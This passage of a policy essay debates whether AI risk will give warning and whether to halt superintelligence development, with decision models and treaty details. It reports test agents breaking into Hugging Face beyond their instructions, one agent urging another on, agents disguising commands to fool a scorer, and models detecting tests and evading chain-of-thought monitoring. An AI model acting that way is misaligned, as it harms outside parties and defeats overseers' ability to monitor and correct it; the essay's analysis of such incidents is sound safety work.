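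Three companies were affected, so carelessness at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. The disclosures also show that the public may learn of a warning months after it occurs, and only if a company chooses to publish it. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. A growing list of incidents therefore partly reflects better reporting, and can't by itself show how fast the danger is growing.

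A different kind of warning comes when a model reaches a level of dangerous capability that its developer defined in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a Critical level for cyber capability. GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High at launch. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It confirmed on 1 September, about seven months after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, that Astra had reached that level.

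That is a much clearer warning than an incident, because OpenAI had written down beforehand what it would count as dangerous. Seven months is also the best available estimate of how much notice such a scale can give, but it is a rough one. OpenAI applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, so the model may not have reached it, and the true interval could be shorter. Critical is the top of the scale, so the framework has no higher cyber level to mark a further increase in danger.

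The Hugging Face attack came seven weeks before any of OpenAI's models had a Critical rating, so anyone relying on that rating as a warning would have learned of the danger only after a real intrusion. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

A threshold also needs someone competent to judge whether a model has crossed it. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* on ControlAI's blog, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which made those judgements.

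### Why later warnings may be harder to read

The investigators could reconstruct the July attack because the agents wrote down their reasoning. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Some others decided it was unethical and refused to take part. If the agents' reasoning had been hidden, the investigators would still have seen the break-in but known much less about why it happened.

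OpenAI's response to the events of July relies heavily on monitoring its models' chains of thought. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests, and for all tool use by Astra-class models. But OpenAI has also reported reduced monitorability for Astra, so people or software reading the model's reasoning are less able to tell what it is doing. OpenAI's main new source of warnings is therefore becoming less reliable as its models improve.

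The transcripts may also be wrong. METR found that in about 7% of those it examined, an agent had disguised the command it was running. These were small trials of the technique against the automated scorer, and METR did not see it used on a large scale. But human investigators read the same transcripts, so a method that deceived the scorer could also deceive them.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has also grown. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The previous section's invented numbers can illustrate the effect, assuming that a dangerous model passes every test it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. If dangerous models recognise 2% of tests, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If they recognise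 20.6%, the chance is about 9%.

On those assumptions, a tenfold rise in test awareness makes a pass noticeably weaker evidence, though far from worthless. The real effect could be larger, because researchers generally detect this awareness in what a model writes, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. A single training run can't establish an industry-wide trend. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has since left the company, says models keep getting better at detecting tests. NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Over 'Broken Culture', Calls For Aviation-Like Safety* summarises his essay but gives no figures.

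The July agents complicate the usual worry that models will hide dangerous behavior when they recognize a test. These agents recognized that they were being tested and focused constantly on the scorer, which made their behavior worse because they prioritized a high score over appearing safe. Evaluation awareness hides danger only when a model is trying to look harmless, and it may expose danger when the model is trying to score high.

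Researchers are also running out of tests that are hard enough. METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a 16-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Above that level METR can tell that a model is very capable but not how capable, so it might miss a sudden speedup in progress.

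### A sudden score and a steady index

The dispute over warnings depends partly on whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps, and measurements from 2026 seem to show both. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, less than six months later, the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

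Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. Progress on the index sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

Both results can be true because success on a hard task often requires getting many steps right in a row. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve about 0.6% of such puzzles. If it improves to 95% per step, it will solve about 60%. Raising the model's accuracy on each step by just over half therefore raises its score about a hundredfold.

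The ARC-AGI-3 scores are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in late July, between the other two results. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success roughly tripled each month from March to July and grew at nearly the same pace from July to September. Three scores from two companies are weak evidence, but they can be explained without a leap in underlying ability.

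Part of the rise may also come from the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark, and on the same day it scored 99.9% when the foundation connected it to the puzzles through software that used features designed by OpenAI. A model's apparent ability can therefore jump suddenly when someone builds better tools around it, which would surprise a regulator who had already tested the model.

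Breaking into a well-defended company also takes many steps. In May the agents were leaving each other notes asking for missing files, and by July they could carry out a whole intrusion. A steady index therefore gives poor warning when a particular dangerous ability appears suddenly. Christiano's side can answer that the separate steps improve visibly before the whole chain works, so evaluators should measure the steps. However, neither benchmark measures what a system would choose to do.

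### Two readings of the summer

OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. ControlAI's Miotti (2026) accepts the term in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a TIME article urging governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. By writing "another", he concedes that there has already been one, so his case now depends on the claim that the next warning might come too late or be the catastrophe itself, rather than on the claim that no warning will come.

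He had already argued for a ban in the online magazine Persuasion in June, so his demand did not depend on the summer's events. Advocates can fairly say that the incidents confirmed a concern they already had. Critics can reply that nobody can judge the strength of the evidence from a demand that was the same before and after it.

Miotti's second September article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, is in some tension with the previous section's pessimism about governments. He says that things can move very quickly once governments understand the risk. His example is that more than 70 British parliamentarians called for ControlAI's bill three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. If he is right, later warnings might also prompt governments to act, which weakens the case for giving up on them.

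The timing of that appeal also fits Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms. The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's part in it had been public since July, and METR had published its findings in August. According to Miotti, one engineer's resignation finally got lawmakers' attention. The resignation added little technical evidence, but it was a simple public event that everyone knew everyone else had seen.

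People who expect gradual progress can also cite that summer's events as support. The July agents resembled the clumsy early deceivers that a commenter on Christiano's post had thought possible. They broke rules and disguised some of their actions, but they wrote out their plans in plain language, and Hugging Face survived. OpenAI also reports that its models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it repeated the test with ChatGPT's software and instructions, which suggests that ordinary safeguards help a great deal.

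Some critics reject the language of warning shots and rogue agents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

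In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that more capable models would necessarily escape human control. They have since partly changed their minds. The Indian Express reports that they now think companies have applied basic controls less well than the pair had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak controls. They still don't think humans are losing control, because the agents were pursuing tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and the agents showed little sign of having lasting goals of their own.

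That reasoning is sound for what happened in July, but it is less reassuring about later systems. A persistent agent with an ordinary goal and no way to achieve it was enough to cause the attack, and OpenAI had no malicious intent in setting that goal. Most of the agents also knew, or could have worked out, that they were acting outside their instructions. One agent hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a deadline. People were able to intervene, but did so only six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

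The two readings differ most over what to expect next. The Indian Express describes what stronger evidence of a loss of control would look like, including agents that pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them or repeatedly break through controls. Elmore and Miotti would presumably answer that by the time anyone had seen all this, it might be too late to act. What happened in July doesn't settle the matter, because the controls that failed were weak and nobody knows how the same agents would have done against strong ones.

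### What this means for the three claims

The incidents weaken the claim that the danger will give no visible sign. Systems far too weak to threaten humanity have already lied, conspired and broken into companies, and they left detailed written records of it. But the strictest form of the claim is about a system clever enough to hide until it can win. The record can't test that, because the evidence so far would look much the same if such a system were hiding successfully.

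The record best supports the claim that warning signs will appear and informed people will disagree about them. OpenAI's responders investigated an alert two weeks before the attack and did not think it serious enough to stop a test. After the attack, people with access to the published reports still disagreed about whether it was an early case of losing control or a failure of ordinary security. Falling monitorability and rising evaluation awareness will probably make such disagreements harder to resolve.

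The claim that governments would waste even a clear warning remains untested, because the summer's warning was not clear in the required sense and only a few months have passed. Early responses have been mixed. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed bans. President Trump called the idea that AI is dangerous a "hoax", and leading AI companies promised at the White House to regulate themselves. OpenAI's decision to let the June test continue shows that an institution can fail to act on a warning it has received, but on-call staff at a company made that decision, and they may have misread what they saw.

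## Halting before danger is shown, and the objection that this is premature

Unreliable warnings do not justify a halt on their own. Nobody can give a city dependable notice of an earthquake, and people respond by strengthening their buildings rather than abandoning them. Advocates of a halt need three further premises to explain why superintelligence calls for something more drastic:

- The harm would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from it and do better next time.
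- The time between a clear sign and the harm may be shorter than the time governments need to respond.
- If a halt turned out to be unnecessary, governments could lift it, and the loss would be bearable.

If all of these hold, halting too late is a much worse mistake than halting too early, because it may kill everyone rather than delay progress by some years. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, treats this as obvious and calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. Few critics deny that an AI takeover would be irreversible. They dispute how likely it is, how much warning people would get, and how much harm a mistaken halt would do.

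### Six months' notice for a two-year job

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a developer catches a model trying to copy itself out of a data centre six months before the first system that nobody could control is built. Governments decide they want a treaty. They take four months to agree to negotiate and eight months to negotiate. They then need twelve more for chip accounting, finding out where the large stocks of AI chips are, who owns them and what they are running. The treaty takes effect 24 months after the warning, which is 18 months too late.

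Governments could also close that gap by preparing in advance. If they had already drafted the text and counted the chips, only the four-month decision would remain, and they would finish with two months to spare. The timing premise therefore supports preparing for a halt at least as well as it supports starting one.

If the danger is close enough, a treaty may be too slow to prevent it. In *AI #194*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, Mowshowitz reports that Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" after METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz also saw a substantial risk but thought people had revised their forecasts too far, and he told readers to be ready for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. If takeover were less than a year away, a treaty that takes two years to agree would come too late even if governments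 began today. Only a faster measure could work in time, such as an order from one government to the few leading companies on its territory.

### What each choice would cost

A simple model shows how the premises interact. Its numbers are invented, and it is useful only for showing what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and q the chance that, if it is real, a warning comes early enough for governments to act. Let C be the harm from a halt, such as lost medicine and growth, and D the harm from a catastrophe. Let h be the chance that a halt holds. If it fails and the danger is real, the catastrophe happens anyway.

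Governments that wait pay nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real and a timely warning comes, they halt at that point, pay C, and still suffer D if the halt fails. If no timely warning comes, they suffer D. The expected cost of waiting is:

p[q(C + (1 − h)D) + (1 − q)D]

Governments that halt now pay C in every case, and suffer D only if the danger is real and the halt fails:

C + p(1 − h)D

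Suppose p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and D = 50C, and let h be the chance that a halt holds. If h is 60%, the expected loss is 3.55C from waiting and 3C from halting now. If h is only 20%, it is 4.55C from waiting and 5C from halting now. Halting now is better only when h is above 38%.

Subtracting one expression from the other shows where this figure comes from. Halting now is better when:

p(1 − q)hD > (1 − pq)C

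The left side is the expected loss that only an early halt prevents, in cases where the danger is real, no warning comes in time and the halt holds. The right side is the expected loss from halting in cases where governments that waited would never have had to halt. With p still at 0.1, the next table gives the chance of a halt holding above which halting now is the better choice.

| Chance of a timely warning (q) | D = 20C | D = 50C | D = 500C |
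|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 38% | 4% |
| 80% | Never better | 92% | 9% |
| 90% | Never better | Never better | 18% |

In the middle column, someone who puts the chance of a timely warning at 50% can support an immediate halt even if it would probably fail, while someone who puts the chance at 80% should support one only if it is almost sure to hold. Gradualists can therefore reject an immediate halt without thinking the danger is small.

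Soares's low opinion of governments lowers q, because a warning that governments ignore is not timely in the sense used here. That strengthens the case for halting now. But the same governments would have to maintain the halt, so his opinion should also lower h, which weakens the case. With D = 50C, a halt with less than a 20% chance of holding is not worth starting now, even if no warning will ever come.

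If D is large enough, a halt can be worth it even when p is small. If p is 1% and q is 0.5, no halt is worth it at D = 50C, but at D = 500C a halt with a 40% chance of holding is. People who count all future generations may put D thousands of times higher. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that an unlimited loss would outweigh any finite benefit, but they doubt that the potential losses from AI are any more unlimited than the gains. Powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which case a halt could also lead to a catastrophe.

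### What the model leaves out

In the model, a halt has the same chance of holding whenever it begins. But a frightening incident might make governments more determined, so a later halt might hold better. In the main example, if a halt after a warning had an 80% chance of holding, a halt today would need at least a 59% chance to be the better choice. But delay could also make a halt harder to keep, as chips spread and developers learn to do more with fewer of them. If a later halt had a 20% chance of holding, a halt today would need at least a 29% chance.

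In the model, a successful halt also ends the danger permanently, but in reality the danger could return when the halt ended. A ten-year halt in which nobody learned how to build these systems safely would only postpone the catastrophe. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could lead governments that wait to impose a needless halt.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that safe superintelligence could reduce most other risks to humanity, so delaying it also leaves people exposed for longer to threats such as engineered pathogens. Delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is a large part of it and to increase it if AI is a small part. For illustration, if all other threats combined carried a 0.1% yearly chance of ending civilisation, a twenty-year halt would add about two percentage points of risk, and it would have to lower the risk from AI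 by more than that to be worthwhile on this measure alone.

### Halting only when a test says so

The main alternative to halting now is the if-then commitment, under which developers stop only when there is evidence that they need to. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In his leading example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, the developer would delay releasing the model or, if necessary, stop developing it.

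People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule. Someone who thinks no AI model will ever have the capability expects the rule to impose almost no burden, while someone who expects the capability next year gets a commitment to act. In the model, a good set of tests raises q.

Advocates of a halt answer that competition leads companies to weaken these promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its rules in 2025 to say that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without them.

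Anthropic withdrew its pledge even though no test had failed. Its new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, because that is when the company would lose the most by pausing. This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary commitments, but weaker evidence against if-then rules in law, because a law would also bind competitors, though only those within its reach. Companies do still slow down briefly. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for several weeks that summer.

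An if-then rule also needs a provision for inconclusive tests. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. Its testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that stops development only when a test shows danger would have allowed that release.

Safety cases reverse the burden of proof. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover and Nathan Sheffield, 2026) discusses a scheme in which a company must argue convincingly that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns. In theory, an inconclusive result would then halt development. Westover and Sheffield, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still reject the scheme.

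They argue that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to judge without settled principles, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Companies would probably go on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Rules this vague would also make it easy for auditors to favour one company over another.

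Westover and Sheffield add that blocking dangerous releases would not be enough, even with a perfect way to identify them, because thieves could steal a model, or the method for making it, before its release. Developers should also stop well before the point of danger, as a driver heading for a cliff should brake early in case the brakes are weaker than expected. Other countries have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, but they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. A rule that halts a company's work after a bad test result could also reduce the number of warnings, because it gives the company a reason to avoid tests in which its model might misbehave.

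As a stopgap, Westover and Sheffield would use blunter rules that don't require judging any particular model. For example, companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or governments might cap the computing power used for that research. They also want an attempt at an international ban, to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Blunt rules suit the problem they describe, but also stop harmless work. Someone must eventually decide when to lift the restrictions, and nobody can do that without a way to judge whether a model is safe. Westover and Sheffield want researchers to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime, so their plan depends on progress in a field they describe as immature.

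Anthropic's chief executive takes a position between the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants laws that require risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but it depends on the company's own belief, which outsiders cannot test.

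### Waiting for harm to show itself

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks it very likely that some form of superintelligence will arrive within twenty years. He nevertheless told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to needs that people already feel. He mainly worries that early rules are hard to change, and that rules based on poor guesses could cause the outcome they were supposed to prevent. For example, lawmakers might focus on AI escaping control when the real problem is a few enormously rich companies, and their rules might cripple the open models that could have kept those companies in check.

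He also expects rules based on training compute to age badly. PauseAI's GPT-4-era limits already have.

Ball raises a further drawback, which the worked model includes in C but doesn't list separately. He accepts that someone determined to build a dangerous open model might succeed, but says that ensuring nobody could would require massive government intrusion into private life. He prefers several imperfect defences that each catch some of what the others miss, such as intelligence work, checks on companies that make DNA to order, and monitoring for outbreaks.

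Ball's principle works best for harms that people survive. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), he says existing agencies would step in if people started using AI for bioweapons and $500 million cyberattacks. They probably would, but they could not step in after an AI takeover. In a post that Shapira quotes in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore says people who wait are hoping for early disasters big enough to convince everyone and small enough to survive. Ball himself told Wiblin that government is best placed to deal with catastrophic or unlikely risks, because markets and insurance handle them badly.

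Ball's own record is the best argument for reacting to evidence as it appears. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, then backed its successor in 2025 after seeing what the new reasoning models could do. In April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability, he concluded in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that leaving AI alone was unlikely to work. He still opposed a licensing agency because he thought it would concentrate too much power over too broad a technology. Evidence changed his mind twice within two years, but only about moderate measures. Advocates of a halt would ask what evidence could persuade him to support one, and whether it could arrive in time.

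### Preparing to absorb the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the danger itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on society to take decades. For catastrophic risks they favour resilience, which means making society better at preventing, withstanding and recovering from harm. They reject non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and that inequality would be one of the likely harms.

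Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people adopt new methods slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to help make decisions about them, and found that most relied on statistical techniques decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its maker tested it, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Experience like this makes hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar caution wherever the stakes are high, which they think would give people plenty of time to respond.

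*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a more recent article in Breakthrough Journal, makes a similar case for modest measures. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the measures needed are less sweeping than alarmed people suppose. The two writers have spent their careers questioning environmental predictions of doom. They claim no special knowledge of AI, and they do take its misuse seriously.

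Resilience is worth having with or without a halt, since better network security and disease monitoring help against many threats. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks arise mainly in deployment, when people put AI to use, and slow adoption protects only at that stage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI, and no customer had adopted them. Resilience also helps only if people survive to recover. Hugging Face's recovery supports Narayanan and Kapoor's approach for systems of that strength, but it is weak evidence that the approach would work for much stronger ones.

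They decline to put probabilities on their predictions, so the worked model cannot resolve the disagreement with them. If the true p is 1%, an early halt seems unjustified unless D is enormous, and their warning about drastic measures is correct. But a policy that relies on their being right results in D if they are wrong.

### Unused chips and weaker laboratories

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, agreed that alignment matters but argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make it harder to achieve. One of her reasons was overhang, the build-up of unused chips and methods during a halt. Suppose the largest training runs would normally quadruple in size each year, and a treaty forbids larger runs for two years while chip factories keep producing. When the treaty ends, a developer can go straight to a run sixteen times the size of the last one. Without the treaty, the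 industry would have reached that size in two steps, and people could have studied the system in between. Such a halt removes the intermediate systems that gradualists count on for warnings.

A treaty that limited chip production as well as training would leave fewer chips to pile up during a halt. Governments could also raise the limit on training in stages, testing models before each increase. Better methods would still accumulate if research continued on paper and in small experiments, so raising the limit in stages would matter even if no chips piled up. The objection is strong against a short pause with a fixed end date, such as the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, and considerably weaker against a halt that ends gradually.

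Belrose's other main reason was that safety researchers learn by experimenting on advanced models, and a pause would leave them with older ones. She pointed to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general system to study and relied on theory. She thought they made little progress, and MIRI's own assessment of its research supports this. But researchers could still study existing models during a halt. In 2026 those models are far more capable than the ones Belrose had in mind, and researchers are still far from understanding them.

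Her objection still creates a problem for advocates who expect a sharp left turn. If lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, safety research during a halt would be valuable, but tests on weaker models would also give useful warnings. If the lessons do not carry over, those tests would not give useful warnings, and much of the research meant to end the halt would fail too. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by relying on smarter people rather than on experiments with today's models. PauseAI and ControlAI say less about what would happen during a halt.

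### Saving the pause for later

Some people who would accept a pause think it would do more good later, when AI systems can help with safety research. Suppose governments and companies will tolerate only one year of delay. If AI later made safety researchers ten times as productive, a one-year pause then would yield as much safety research as a ten-year pause now. Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different method in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

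This plan needs someone to stop at the right moment, when AI is capable enough to be useful but not yet dangerous. That moment might be short, because the same systems would be speeding up work on their successors. Westover's comparison with braking near a cliff is especially apt here. AI's help with safety research may also come late. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra, though exceptionally capable by most measures, underperformed on safety research tasks. If abilities useful for safety lag behind general abilities, AI might become dangerous before it can help much with safety.

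The assumption that only a fixed amount of delay is possible may also be wrong. An early pause might use up people's patience, or it might give governments practice and make the next pause easier. Nobody has tried an early pause or a later one, so the argument for saving the pause depends on a guess about politics as well as a guess about technology.

### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom's paper is mainly about deaths that superintelligence could prevent, which advocates of a halt seldom count. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence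 at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, then raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would drop to 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long it would be worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in AI risk outweighs the ordinary deaths during that year. The table below applies this reasoning to the life expectancies he uses, with an invented starting risk of 50% that falls by the same proportion each year.

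| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | 50% |
| 10% | After about nine years | 19% |
| 40% | After just under five years | 5% |
| 90% | After about twenty months | 1% |

In Bostrom's results, very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours one because the risk soon becomes small. Most of the delays he finds worthwhile last less than ten years. But he also finds that it is best never to launch if the starting risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. MIRI believes something close to this about research at people's present level of ability, so his results do not refute its position. They do challenge people who put the risk at 10% or 20% and still want a halt of several decades.

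His death toll also gives a rough estimate of C in the earlier model. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, out of roughly eight billion. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths from its first day, killing everyone would be about 130 times as bad as a one-year halt and 13 times as bad as a ten-year halt. With p at 10% and q at 50%, a one-year halt is worth starting if it has more than about a 15% chance of holding, and a ten-year halt is never worth starting. If p is 50%, a ten-year halt is worth starting if it has more than about a 23% chance of holding.

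That estimate of C is far too high in one respect, because no technology reaches everyone on its first day. A halt on more powerful systems would also leave people free to use the existing ones. Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could transform medicine and the economy. If so, a halt would give up only the additional benefit of stronger models.

The larger dispute is about whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and notes that his earlier work on future generations reached a different result, that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that judging the best timing overall would require considering other important factors.

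In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds that caveat inadequate and fears that policymakers will take the calculation literally. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. A surgery patient agrees to the risk, but here a few companies would be imposing it on everyone. Haggstrom would require at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. By the same standard, advocates of a halt should ask whether people who are dying now would agree to wait.

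An earlier forum post, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, is about the incentives of decision-makers. Its author was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. If so, the leaders of AI companies may have good personal reasons to move faster than the public would want.

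### Whether a halt could be undone

All these calculations treat the harm from a mistaken halt as limited, which is true only if development would start again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that it might not. The writer says AI progress in the short run depends on growing investment, which in turn depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

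Grace thinks a halt is unlikely to last an extremely long time, though she admits she may be missing something. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will want it too, and she sees no reason to trust them less than people today. The fear has some historical support. Winter and Bullock observe that regulations tend to last longer than the people who write them expect. They cite the argument that regulation made nuclear power too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from the resulting air pollution.

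A badly designed halt could also cause either an AI winter or a hardware overhang, but hardly both in full. If investors leave and factories stop making AI chips, development will restart slowly, with little hardware to cause a sudden jump. If chips pile up because investors expect the halt to end, development will restart easily. PauseAI's halt would end on stated conditions, which gives investors some reason to wait, whereas ControlAI's ban has no provision for ending and would be the hardest to undo.

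### Building the brakes first

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality." Bullock is senior policy director at LawAI, an institute that studies the law of AI. Under their strategy, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, while building the expertise, legal powers and access to information they would need to regulate well if they later decide to. The strategy is radical only in its spending. Winter and Bullock would support a measure with a 95% chance of wasting money, because a 5% chance of improving humanity's most important transition is worth far more than the budget.

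The two lawyers distrust early rules because governments predict technology badly. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. But they reject waiting for proof of danger, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible powers takes years. Advocates of a halt share this premise about timing, but the lawyers use it to argue for building government capacity instead. They consider a treaty against frontier AI development bad policy and see no realistic chance of one in the near future. They suggest that people who disagree should support their proposals anyway while campaigning for stronger measures.

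MIRI's off-switch is a version of this idea, so the two camps could work on much of this together. In the worked model, preparation raises q because governments could act on a shorter warning. If it raised q from 50% to 80%, halting now would be the better choice only if the halt had more than a 92% chance of holding, up from 38%. But preparation would also make any halt more likely to hold, which counts in favor of halting early.

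The weak point is the decision to use the new powers. Winter and Bullock want governments to act if it "becomes clear that regulation is needed", but advocates of a halt doubt that this will become clear in time. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the June test run but did not. A government with an off-switch could make the same mistake unless it had decided in advance under what conditions to use it.

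## What a halt agreement would forbid and how it would be checked

Of the three groups, MIRI has written the most detailed text on what a halt would forbid, who would check compliance, and how violations would be handled. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI treats the numbers in it as best guesses that would need further study. Many of the provisions follow treaties on nuclear, chemical and naval weapons. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, said that states had done similar things before "to some extent", but he did not claim that the plan was normal.

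Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce ASI, parties also give up activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Most of the later articles define that phrase in terms of things an inspector can count.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and update the definitions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the head of this body could change a key threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore block any lasting change. This veto would keep one government from weakening the halt, but it would also let one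 government stop the others from tightening a limit that has become too loose.

### Limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over all the training code and data beforehand and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

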